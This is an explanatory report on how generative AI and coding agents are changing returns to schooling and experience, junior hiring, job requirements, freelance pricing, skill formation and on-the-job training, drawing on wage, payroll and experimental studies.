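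Some habits seem to help. All the participants in that study who ended up understanding their work had asked the agent questions along the way or given it critical guidance. One expert started with simple methods and let the agent add complexity only later, so that a person could still follow the result. According to IT之家, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest designing agents to present the best case for both options or to ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not be enough, because the agent often changed the minds of participants who had already taken a side.

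All of these habits take time, and a firm can't easily see whether that time is useful. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that a record of approvals and rejections looks the same whether the reviewer thought hard or approved everything without reading it. A careful reviewer may even look worse, because careful participants in Ma and colleagues' study finished less. A firm could test reviewers by planting mistakes, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, and counting how many each one catches. Otherwise it has little basis for paying a careful reviewer more than a careless one with the same qualifications.

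## What employers pay for

Employers can't easily see how carefully an applicant would check an AI agent's work, but they can see a degree and a work history. Government surveys record similar information, so economists looking for scarce skills mostly estimate how much a year of schooling or experience raises pay.

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses schooling as a rough measure of codified knowledge and experience as a rough measure of tacit knowledge. It estimates how the price of each kind of knowledge changed in the United States after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

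### Why AI might lower one return and raise the other

In their model, a worker's output depends on codified and tacit knowledge. The codified part is E + M, where E is what the worker learned at school and M is what the AI supplies. Because the model simply adds the two together, a fact from the machine is as good as a fact in the worker's head. The return to a year of schooling is then

r = λ × c × h,

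where λ (lambda) is the proportion by which a year of school adds to E, c is how strongly output depends on codified knowledge, and h = E / (E + M) is the share of the codified knowledge that comes from the worker.

If λ = 0.15 and c = 0.5, then without AI (h = 1) a year of schooling raises pay by about 7.5 percent. If the AI supplies codified knowledge equal to 9 percent of the worker's own, h falls to about 0.92 and the return to 6.9 percent. If it supplies as much as the worker has, the return is half what it was without AI. Educated workers may still produce more than before, but a payroll clerk who never studied tax bands can get them from the AI, so having studied them makes less difference to pay.

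The prediction about experience also assumes that codified and tacit knowledge are complements. If every clerk can get the rules from an agent, a clerk who senses that a total looks wrong stands out more. People learn fastest in their first years of practice, so the return to experience should rise most there. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also allow some experience to become obsolete, such as knowing the quirks of software that an agent now operates. Obsolescence matters more late in a career, when another year of practice teaches less, so in the model experience can gain value early and lose it late. The wage data can't separately confirm that the two kinds of knowledge are complements.

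### What a year of schooling pays

Levy Yeyati and colleagues used about 656,000 earnings records from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, from 2018 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by an index of AI exposure that other researchers had built before ChatGPT. They compared the most exposed quarter, which includes software developers, lawyers and financial managers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes truck drivers, waiters and construction labourers. Within each occupation, they measured how much earnings rose with schooling, and how that changed after November 2022. They estimated the effect of AI as the change in the most exposed occupations minus the change in the least exposed.

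The results are in log points. One log point is a difference of 0.01 between the natural logarithms of two wages. Small differences in log points are almost the same as percentages (5 log points is 5.1 percent), but larger ones are not. Before ChatGPT, pay in the exposed occupations was 65 log points, or about 92 percent, higher than in the others.

In exposed occupations, the return to a year of schooling fell from 7.5 log points to 6.9, while in the least exposed it stayed at 1.7. After adjusting for other differences, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.55 log points. In an exposed occupation, someone with four more years of schooling than a colleague would earn about 35 percent more (30 log points) at the earlier return and about 32 percent more (27.6 log points) at the later one. If the colleague earns $30 an hour, the more educated worker's wage falls from about $40.50 to $39.54.

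The gap between exposed and unexposed occupations had been steady in the years before the release. The estimate barely changes when Levy Yeyati and colleagues leave out computer occupations, so layoffs at technology firms don't explain the fall. With a different exposure index, the fall is 0.42.

There is still reason to doubt that machine knowledge is pushing down the return to schooling. If it were, we would expect the effect to grow as models improved. The estimated fall was 0.91 log points in the first year after the release, when few firms had reorganised around AI, but it was smaller on average in later years, even though models had improved greatly.

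The estimated fall in the return to schooling also depends on how one handles the highest salaries. The survey hides earnings above a cap, which affects 11.5 percent of records in exposed occupations and 0.7 percent in the others, and the Census Bureau changed how it fills in those values in April 2023. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat a hidden salary as at least the cap and estimate the rest with a statistical model. When they instead used the Census Bureau's values as actual salaries, the fall shrank to 0.09, practically nothing. They reasonably argue that this check is too harsh because it gives all top earners in a month the same wage, whatever their education. Applying the old cap to every year gives a fall of 0.53. A working paper by Absawy, using the same survey, reported a rising education premium.

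*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) offers some support from outside the United States. It reports that the pay premium associated with AI exposure shrinks as education rises. The premium also turns negative in the most competitive parts of the job market, so the number of rival applicants may matter as much as what AI can do.

### What a year of experience pays

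In exposed occupations, the return to another year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for someone three years out of school. It showed no clear change at fifteen years and fell by 0.12 log points at twenty-five. The change turns from positive to negative at about eighteen years.

The estimates describe how much more each additional year of experience pays, so they don't mean that younger workers gained and older ones lost. Added up, the yearly changes widened the pay lead over a complete beginner by about 2.8 log points for a worker with eighteen years' experience and by about 2.4 for one with twenty-five.

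Levy Yeyati and colleagues also estimate that a graduate with fifteen years' experience in an exposed occupation earns 3.2 log points less than if pay there had changed as it did in less exposed jobs. Combining that figure with the yearly changes gives the implied loss at other points in a graduate's career.

| Years since leaving school | Change in what one more year pays (log points) | Implied change in a graduate's pay (log points) |
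|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.26 | −5.1 |
| 5 | +0.23 | −4.6 |
| 15 | no clear change | −3.2 |
| 25 | −0.12 | −3.5 |

So graduates at every stage earned less than they otherwise would have, and those at the start lost most. The return to early experience rose mainly because beginners fell further behind, so it supports the popular argument less than the rise alone would suggest. People with practical knowledge did better than people without it in the same jobs, but their pay didn't rise relative to that of workers elsewhere. The implied figures are approximate because they rely on a simple curve, and more flexible curves give less precise estimates for the first few years.

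The early-career gain was larger among workers with a college credential, at 0.43 log points for workers three years out of school. But it was much weaker under the alternative exposure index, which measures how much a language model could speed up an occupation's tasks. The late-career decline appears under both indexes, although exposed and unexposed occupations may already have been diverging for late-career workers before ChatGPT.

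### Fewer young people on the payroll

Earnings surveys cover only people who have jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employment instead, using ADP payroll records from a fixed set of firms that together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is now 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 percent below in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

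Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell because firms hired fewer of them, even though those already in the jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. Base pay hardly differed with exposure. Starting salaries for young people showed no obvious relationship with AI exposure, and software developers aged 22 to 25 even got somewhat larger raises than older developers for a while. Base pay leaves out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in high-paying exposed jobs. Firms may also prefer to hire fewer people rather than lower salaries, so a fall in the value of beginners' work could reduce hiring well before it reduces pay.

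Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by the kind of knowledge they need. They measured reliance on codified knowledge by the formal education a job requires and by subjects such as mathematics and law. They measured reliance on tacit knowledge by required work experience, on-the-job training, and activities such as coaching others and resolving conflicts. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, while mid-career and senior employment grew faster in those that rely more on tacit knowledge. After adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, only the tacit knowledge pattern remains.

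Employment also varies with how people use AI. Records of conversations with Claude indicate whether people in an occupation mostly hand tasks over to the model or work through them with it. Youth employment fell about 10 percent for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over. Among workers over 40, employment was slightly higher in occupations where people more often worked through tasks with the model.

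Brynjolfsson and colleagues are careful to describe these as patterns and not as effects of AI. They raise three main concerns:

- Exposed occupations had unusual trends before ChatGPT. Youth employment in them rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations during the pandemic, then fell by about 30. Some 13 points of that fall only undid the boom. The other 17 took it below the level of 2018 and 2019.
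- Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 points to 9. It is hard to separate exposure from education, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates.
- The gap is much smaller in a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, small enough to be chance, against 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and disagree mostly about education, health and public administration.

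The education problem matters most for students. If AI replaces what people learn at university, a job's high share of graduates is part of how AI affects it, and adjusting for that share removes some of the real effect. If graduates' prospects worsened for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted figure is better. The data aren't enough to determine which is right. Rising interest rates look like a weaker explanation, because adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them leaves the gap unchanged. The fall was also sharpest in the states that use Claude most relative to their workforce.

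### How both can happen at once

Junior hiring can fall while the return to early experience rises, because the return is measured only among people who have jobs. Suppose a firm used to hire ten graduates a year at $30 an hour and paid people with three years' experience $34. It now hires eight at $30 and pays the experienced people $34.50 to keep them. The pay gap has grown from $4 to $4.50, so a survey will show a higher return to experience. The two graduates the firm no longer hires don't appear in the occupation's earnings data.

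Levy Yeyati and colleagues' model explains both changes. New graduates bring mostly codified knowledge, which the firm can now get from AI, while workers three years ahead of them also bring some practice. The firm then wants fewer new graduates and values the early years of practice more.

An ordinary slowdown in hiring could produce a similar pattern. Suppose a group of 100 young workers needs 30 new hires a year to stay the same size, because people leave or age out of it, while a group of 100 workers in their forties needs only 10. If firms cut all hiring by a fifth, the young group shrinks to 94 and the older group to 98. A slowdown that was worse in exposed occupations, for any reason, would therefore reduce employment most among young people in them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find some evidence against this explanation, since the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree,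 where people start work earlier.

Changes in whom firms hire and keep could also distort the measured return to experience. If firms became choosier about beginners, the ones they hired would be better and earn more, making the early return look smaller. If firms kept only the best people from earlier intakes, the return would look larger. Levy Yeyati and colleagues can't rule out such changes.

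### What the job advertisements ask for

Firms can also keep a job and change what it involves. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) studied 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. One language model listed the tasks in each advertisement, and another judged whether AI could halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. Based on these judgments, a technical consultant's job that involved building web applications scored 0.87 out of 1, and a retail sales job scored 0.07.

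Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From late 2023, about 52 percent of the decline came from firms advertising fewer of the exposed jobs, about 39 percent from changes in the tasks within similar jobs, and the rest from both happening together. For senior jobs, about 71 percent of the change came from which jobs firms advertised. The causes were more mixed for junior jobs, so graduates may find fewer vacancies and different work in those that remain.

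This is a problem for the studies of pay and employment, which give each occupation a fixed exposure score. If firms have since rewritten a job around AI, its score is based on work that people no longer do. Wang and colleagues also found that advertisements for senior jobs are more exposed on average than those for junior jobs, so exposure alone doesn't explain why young workers have fared worse. How workers fare seems to depend on whether they add anything beyond the exposed tasks.

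Researchers still disagree about whether junior vacancies fell more than senior ones. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Iscenko and Curto Millet, which found that junior and senior vacancies in occupations exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. They also cite Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that AI adoption was not the main cause of falling employment among young workers in Denmark.

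The consultancy PwC divides jobs in a way that is closer to the popular argument. Its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports that "professionalised" jobs are growing twice as fast as "democratised" ones, in which AI makes the work easier for non-experts, and have had 42 percent higher wage growth since 2021. The 42 percent compares growth rates, so if pay in democratised jobs rose by 10 percent, pay in professionalised jobs rose by about 14 percent. ITPro's *AI is creating a 'two-track' labor market* gives radiologists and recruiters as examples of professionalised jobs, and IT service managers and medical secretaries as examples of democratised ones.

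PwC also reports a split in entry-level jobs in *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026), a press release on the same research. AI-exposed US entry-level roles that ask for traditionally senior skills, such as judgement and leadership, have grown 35 percent since 2019, while other entry-level roles have shrunk by 10 percent. Some of that growth may be relabelling, since adding "sound judgement" to an old advertisement could move a job from the shrinking group to the growing one without changing the work or the pay. PwC analysed more than a billion advertisements, which provide a lot of evidence about what employers ask for but don't show whom they hired. The firm also advises companies on AI, and the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT.

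### Freelancers who compete on price

The strongest evidence against the popular argument comes from freelance work. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026 to see whether clients now care less about a freelancer's skills and more about the price.

Siddiq and Zhang turned the text of each profile into numbers that represent its meaning, then used these to predict how many contracts each freelancer would get in a quarter. They calculated how much four kinds of information added to the prediction: how freelancers described themselves, their education and work history, their reputation on the platform, and their hourly rate. After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of the first three fell by about 7.8 percent in the most exposed type of work relative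 to unexposed work, while the contribution of the hourly rate rose by about 1.1 percent. In the last year of the data, the fall was 10.1 percent and the rise was 1.8 percent.

Much of the first result follows from arithmetic. The contributions have to add up to predicted demand, and contracts in the most exposed work fell by about 7 percent, so at least one contribution had to fall, as Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge. They emphasise that the contribution of profile information fell while that of price rose. But a profile also shows what kind of work a freelancer does. If clients need fewer translators, the word "translator" will predict fewer contracts, even if clients who still hire one care as much about skill as before.

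A second test is more informative because it compares freelancers with strong and weak profiles. After ChatGPT, the gap in demand between them narrowed by about 6 percent more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, and by about 10 percent more in the last year, when demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers. However, when Siddiq and Zhang randomly shuffled the exposure scores among types of work, the gap changed at least as much in about 35 percent of shuffles for the whole period and 17 percent for the last year. For the last year, the two shifts occurred together in only 0.5 percent of shuffles.

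The most exposed work on Upwork is translation, which scores 0.80, followed by creative writing at 0.67 and other writing at 0.62. Back-end and full-stack software development scores only 0.05, because the index measures what a language model could do alone, not what a coding agent can do. Software developers are therefore close to the unexposed comparison group. If agents have also made clients less willing to pay for skilled programmers, this study would not detect this and would understate the change for writers and translators.

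The study can't show whether domain knowledge protects a freelancer either. A legal translator has to know law as well as two languages, but Siddiq and Zhang gave legal, medical and general translation the same score of 0.80. Upwork jobs are also usually separate tasks with clear results, done for clients who rarely have a long relationship with the freelancer, which is quite different from keeping one company's payroll running for ten years.

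### Programmers and people who know the field

None of these studies makes the ideal comparison, which would track how much people who know payroll law are paid relative to people who know algorithms as coding agents spread. The closest ones compare pay by industry, occupation or programming language.

Davis reports in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas) that employment in computer systems design and related services has fallen 5 percent since the release of ChatGPT, while average weekly pay there has risen 16.7 percent, against 7.5 percent nationally. (Bessen's count of developers rose over the same period, but it includes the many who work in other industries.) Some of the pay increase may come from firms having fewer juniors. If a firm with 30 juniors earning $1,200 a week and 70 seniors earning $2,000 moves to 20 juniors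 and 75 seniors, it has 5 percent fewer staff and its average pay rises about 4 percent, without anybody getting a raise. That would explain a little under half of the gap between pay growth in the industry and nationally.

Davis also calculated an experience premium for 205 occupations, which is the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds beginners' pay. The median is 40 percent. It is below 10 percent for fast-food cooks and ticket agents, and above 100 percent for lawyers, insurance underwriters and credit analysts. One standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points a year lower in occupations with no premium, and about 0.2 points a year higher in occupations with some of the highest premiums. At the median premium, there was almost no relationship. Autor and Thompson's theory would predict this pattern if AI takes over the hard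 part of beginners' jobs and the easy part of experienced workers' jobs.

Lawyers and underwriters have plenty of domain knowledge, so this is some support for Brethorst and Lokshin. But the measure doesn't separate domain knowledge from other things that grow with seniority, such as a client list or responsibility for a team. The gains are also small. At 0.2 points a year, pay would be 1 percent higher after about five years.

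*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) uses salary surveys of developers from the programming site Stack Overflow for 2019 to 2025. The extra pay for knowing a particular language fell more for junior than for senior developers in 11 of 17 languages. If either result were equally likely for each language, 11 or more would come out this way about one time in six, so this is only weak evidence that knowing a particular language has lost more value for beginners.

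### What schooling and years of experience leave out

Schooling and experience are measures too crude to test the popular argument. A year of schooling counts the same whether a person spent it on algorithms, nursing, accounting or literature. Some of those courses teach theory, and others teach the codified part of a field, such as tax law. The fall in the return to schooling is therefore evidence about both together and doesn't show which has lost more value. Employers may also pay for a degree partly because it signals that someone is able and persistent. If AI gives them another way to judge applicants, or makes coursework a worse signal, the return can fall even if what people learned is as valuable as before.

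The return to schooling in Levy Yeyati and colleagues' study is also based on comparisons of people within the same occupation. It therefore leaves out the gain from entering a well-paid occupation, which may be the main way a degree raises pay. They cite work by Deming, who found that the pay advantage of US college graduates grows from 27 percent at age 25 to 60 percent at 55, largely because graduates move into professional jobs where pay rises more with experience.

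The survey has no question about experience either, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues calculate it as age minus years of schooling minus six. A 40-year-old with a four-year degree has 18 years of experience by this formula (40 − 16 − 6), whether that person spent them all in payroll, took six years out to raise children or became a programmer last spring. The formula also can't distinguish knowledge of one firm from knowledge of a whole trade.

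Years in a job are also an imperfect sign of tacit knowledge. A survey would count all ten years the payments engineer spent building expertise that the engineer now calls "promptable".

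## How people become experts when machines do the practice work

The payments engineer learned the field by writing payment software for employers. Most experts learn this way, by doing routine paid work. If agents now do that work, fewer people may become experts, and expertise could become scarce even if demand for it does not grow.

Pay for a skill rises when employers want more of it or when fewer people can offer it. Wage data look the same in both cases, but students' prospects are very different. Suppose 100 students want to become payroll specialists, who earn $60,000 a year (these numbers are invented). If demand grows and pay rises to $80,000, all 100 can train and earn that much. If firms instead cut their training posts from 100 to 25, and the shortage pushes pay up to $80,000, only 25 students earn that much and the other 75 take jobs at $40,000. The average student then earns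 $50,000, which is less than the $60,000 specialists earned before the cut.

Theory is less exposed to this danger than tacit domain knowledge, because universities teach algorithms whether or not firms hire beginners.

### Learning a library with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a randomised trial from Anthropic on what people learn from a coding task when AI helps them. They recruited 52 software developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had a GPT-4o chat assistant in a sidebar, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct answer if they asked.

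Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs, including a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. They then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio. They knew the quiz was coming but were told to finish the task as fast as they could.

Developers with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 percent. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen developer without the assistant would outscore a randomly chosen developer with it about 70 percent of the time. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that chance could explain. The score gap was widest on debugging questions. Anthropic says the likely reason is that developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

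Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the assistant's users by how they had worked with it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| They began with questions but ended up handing over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| It found and fixed their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
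| It wrote the code, then they asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| They asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| They asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people who relied on the assistant to write or repair code averaged about 33 percent on the quiz. The 12 who used it to understand what was going on averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as people who had no AI. But the groups were small, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those curious enough to ask for explanations might have done well anyway.

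The quiz came straight after a short task, so the trial can't show what people would remember a month later. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, according to a table in the paper, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The trial is therefore better evidence about experienced developers picking up a new tool than about beginners learning the trade. Participants used a chat assistant, and a coding agent gives people even less reason to look at the code.

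Shen and Tamkin think the lost knowledge matters because somebody has to notice when an agent's code is wrong, even though a developer who has one may never need to write Trio code by hand. Their participants lost the most skill in debugging.

### Patent lawyers with the AI taken away

Testing whether AI harms learning at work requires a longer experiment that ends with a test people take without AI. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American law firms. A patent lawyer's main job is to write claims, the sentences that define what an invention's owner can stop others from making. Learning to word them takes years, because a claim that is too narrow protects little and one that is too broad may fail in court.

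Ninety of the lawyers, chosen at random, got an AI drafting assistant for three months, and the other 43 worked without it. After 10 days and again after 90, all of them drafted part of a patent from an inventor's notes, and only the lawyers with the assistant could use AI. At 90 days they also corrected a draft full of planted errors, all without AI. This exercise resembles the way patent lawyers check each other's work for words such as "must" and "essential", which can needlessly narrow a patent. Attorneys from another firm graded everything without knowing who had used the assistant.

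The AI assistant raised lawyers' drafting scores by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and by 0.38 after 90, and junior lawyers, those with less than seven years' experience, gained most. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) reports that lawyers who had used AI for three months still scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others when they did a correction task without it. Senior lawyers were 0.45 ahead, while juniors showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that juniors had more strong results and more weak ones. In Lichtenberg's *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (2026), Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" and suggests that people need a foundation before they can turn AI's help into their own skill.

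So three months of AI use didn't make either group worse on average, and the seniors seem to have learned from it. The finding about juniors is much less certain than the headlines suggest. According to the Korean summary *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), only 24 juniors did the unaided task, and just 7 of them belonged to the group without AI. If scores vary from person to person by one standard deviation, the difference between a group of 17 and a group of 7 has a standard error of

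√(1/17 + 1/7) ≈ 0.45.

A sample like this could easily show no effect even if the true effect were a gain as large as the seniors' or a loss of the same size.

Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every task. Google supplied the tool, paid for the study and employs all of Autor's co-authors, and the lawyers' firms do patent work for Google. The juniors were already qualified lawyers, with up to seven years in practice, so they all had more of a foundation than a student deciding what to learn.

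If the result holds, the experienced engineers Brethorst was advising would get better at their field by working with AI, so newcomers would have further to go to catch up.

### Skills that people stop using

Experts can also lose a skill. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can turn into cancer. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before they began routinely using an AI system that detects them, and in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it afterward. The AI was not assigned at random, so something else, such as a change in the mix of patients, may have contributed to the drop.

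The doctors seem to have got worse and the senior lawyers better. This may be because a lawyer with a drafting assistant still spends the day reading and correcting patent language, which is what the final test measured, while a doctor whose software finds the growths no longer has to search as hard. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study fit this explanation, since those who kept thinking about the code learned about as much as those without AI. If this explanation is right, how much AI damages a skill depends on whether the job still exercises it.

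Software developers who direct agents may be more like the doctors. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes a path on which developers become "hollow orchestrators", approving work they can no longer judge. The paper draws on an August 2026 survey that asked 331 Microsoft developers whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. About 45 percent described doing familiar work faster, 37 percent work that had been out of reach, and 12 percent new kinds of work such as directing agents.

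The survey did not test anyone's judgement, and its question invited positive answers, so it warns that developers could become hollow orchestrators but does not measure a decline. Choudhuri and colleagues think developers can avoid this if they keep learning from the agent while writing down their own standards for it to follow. The advice is sensible for the firm and for the quality of the work, but it exposes the developer to the Codifier's Curse, because any colleague's agent can then follow the same standards.

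### How trainees pay for their training

People learn a trade on the job only if a firm is willing to train them. The economist Gary Becker explained why firms might refuse. If a firm pays to teach skills that are useful at other firms, a rival can hire the worker afterwards and get the training for free. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, describes the usual way around this. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, so it recovers the cost of training before the associate can leave.

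AI can now do much of that review. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) model how this affects trainees who work in exchange for training because they have no money and cannot credibly promise to pay later. AI raises the level of skill at which a trainee's work becomes useful, because a machine does the simpler work almost free. It can also make a fully trained person more productive. They find that training is sure to remain at least as profitable as before if a graduate working with AI produces more than e (Euler's number, about 2.718) times as much as AI alone.

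A simplified version shows where that number comes from. Suppose the trainee works unpaid until time T, and a fully trained person produces work worth G a year. People value money less the longer they have to wait for it, at a rate r. A trainee who can already produce x a year could leave and earn x a year elsewhere. The firm keeps what the trainee produces, so it wants to teach quickly, but a trainee who learns too much too early will leave. The fastest schedule that keeps the trainee makes leaving and staying equally attractive at every moment t:

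x(t)/r = (G/r) · e^(−r(T − t)), so x(t) = G · e^(−r(T − t)).

Each year's work is then worth G · e^(−rT) when discounted back to the start, however far into the training it comes, so the whole arrangement is worth T · G · e^(−rT) to the firm. A longer training period gives the firm more years of unpaid work but means starting with a less capable trainee. The best length for the firm is T = 1/r, when the trainee begins at G/e.

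Suppose AI can do, almost for free, any work worth up to A a year. If G/e is greater than A, even the newest trainee works above the AI's level, and the firm has no reason to change the training. If G/e is less than A, the trainee has to start at A, which leaves less to teach. Training then lasts T = ln(G/A)/r years and is worth T · A to the firm.

The table applies this to a payroll consultancy, using invented figures and a rate r of 20 percent.

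| AI alone produces, per year | A graduate produces, per year | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $200,000 | 4 | 5 years | $368,000 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | $347,000 |
| $160,000 | $200,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | $179,000 |
| $160,000 | $500,000 | 3.1 | 5 years | $920,000 |

If it costs the consultancy $200,000 in senior staff's time to train a newcomer to a useful level, the firm would stop training when AI produces $160,000 a year and graduates only $200,000, even though a graduate is still better than the machine. It would keep training if AI also raised graduates' output to $500,000. As AI improves, a trainee's value to the firm falls slowly at first and then abruptly. It falls only 6 percent when AI's output doubles from $50,000 to $100,000, and then by about half of what remains when AI's output rises to $160,000.

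Nobody has measured this ratio for software, and both parts of it are changing. METR's time horizons show the floor rising quickly. The ceiling depends on how much an experienced person adds to an agent, and that remains uncertain from the earlier evidence on checking and domain knowledge.

In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo discusses remedies such as trainees accepting lower pay for longer, or governments subsidising training with grants and loans, but either would be expensive. Rayo prefers that universities teach broadly useful principles, so that graduates start above AI's level. Theory would then help graduates get into a firm, where they could pick up domain knowledge. But models are already very good at textbook theory, so graduates who have only that may still start below AI's level.

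### Who learns from whom

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) shows that automation can damage training even if every beginner still has a job. In the model, experts differ in skill, and each beginner works for one expert and ends up with that expert's skill. Beginners compete for places with the best experts by accepting low pay. But pay can't go below zero, and beginners can't borrow to pay for training because lenders can't repossess skills, so routine work is all they can offer in exchange for training.

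In another invented example, four payroll experts have skills of 100, 90, 60 and 40, and there are twelve beginners. Each project needs one expert and four beginners, so the three best experts each run a project and the weakest has no staff. If a project's value equals its expert's skill, total output is 250. The beginners' average skill when they become experts is about 83.

Then automation cuts the routine work, and a project needs only three beginners. The best three experts each let one beginner go, and the fourth expert hires all three. Output rises to 290 and all twelve beginners still have jobs, so employment statistics would not show a problem. But the next generation's average skill falls to 72.5, because a quarter of them learned from the weakest expert.

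The result reverses if automation also saves enough of the experts' time. If the two best could each run two projects of three beginners, output would be 380 and the next generation's skill would average 95. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement than like this, perhaps because an expert can pay attention to only so many people.

There is little direct evidence so far. Ide cites anecdotal reports of graduates going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, and older research showing that people who start work in a weak job market earn less for years afterwards. The fall in junior hiring in AI-exposed occupations suggests that some beginners get no mentor at all. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), an interview study of software engineers, several senior engineers described using AI for tasks that juniors used to learn on. One said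 their start-up had let many juniors go. Another, at a large enterprise, could now do most of the juniors' work but said the juniors still had much the same jobs, with AI added. A firm that can plan beyond this quarter's costs may have more reason to keep its juniors.

Even a complete halt to training would take a long time to cause a shortage. If careers last 40 years and experts are spread evenly across all ages, a field that trains nobody loses 2.5 percent of its experts a year. If training stopped at the start of 2027, the field would be 10 percent smaller in 2031, when a student who starts a degree in 2027 begins work, and 25 percent smaller in 2037. This would make experts scarce only if models still couldn't do their work by then. That is a risky assumption to make about a decade from now, when the length of task that models can complete doubles every few months.

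### Whether AI can do the teaching

In both models, a beginner can get expert knowledge only from an expert. But an AI that explains its work whenever anyone asks may teach better than a busy senior engineer, and some experiments support this.

Four professors at the University of Minnesota ran a randomised trial in which about 100 second- and third-year law students did four tasks in sequence. According to Midwest Frontier AI, one group could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the beginning, and the other could use it only to edit at the end. The students who had AI at the start did better later, even after losing access to it. American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, attributes this to a stronger understanding of the legal rules. But some of the stronger writers did worse after using AI to revise their work.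 Schwarcz still doubts that first-year students should use it much, because they need the core skills first.

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Learning not cheating* that AI can build skill by giving learners good examples, fitted to their own work, when they need them. A beginner who asks an agent to write a payroll program could study the code as one of these examples.

These results are consistent with Shen and Tamkin's. The law students used AI to understand the rules before applying them, much as the better-scoring developers asked about concepts. The developers who learned least had asked for the finished product. So how much people learn may depend less on whether they have AI than on what they want from it, and employers mostly want the finished product. Software can push people to think, for example by making them commit to an answer before they see the machine's.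 The review of AI and lost skills reports that deliberate friction reduced overreliance on AI, but that people liked the tools less.

Legal rules are also codified, and a model learned them from the same books as the students. It is harder to see how a model would teach someone to notice when a payroll total looks wrong. One way is to have an agent generate a thousand payrolls with known mistakes, which a beginner could work through in a few months without putting anybody's wages at risk. Accounting firms are trying something similar. KPMG has built a tax simulator and Deloitte has redesigned how it trains auditors, according to The Signal. As of September, the only published results for such schemes were satisfaction scores, with no evidence that the skills carried over to real work.

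## What future engineers are advised to study

Universities are rebuilding courses around AI before anyone knows how well the new versions work. Computing teachers debated the changes at panels and workshops throughout 2026, but they still disagree about what students should learn first and how long students should write code themselves before handing the work to an agent.

### Knowing what an abstraction hides

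In computing, an abstraction lets people use something without dealing with how it works. A programmer can ask for employee 4,017's record without knowing how the computer finds it. A coding agent hides much more, since a person can describe a whole program in English and never see the code.

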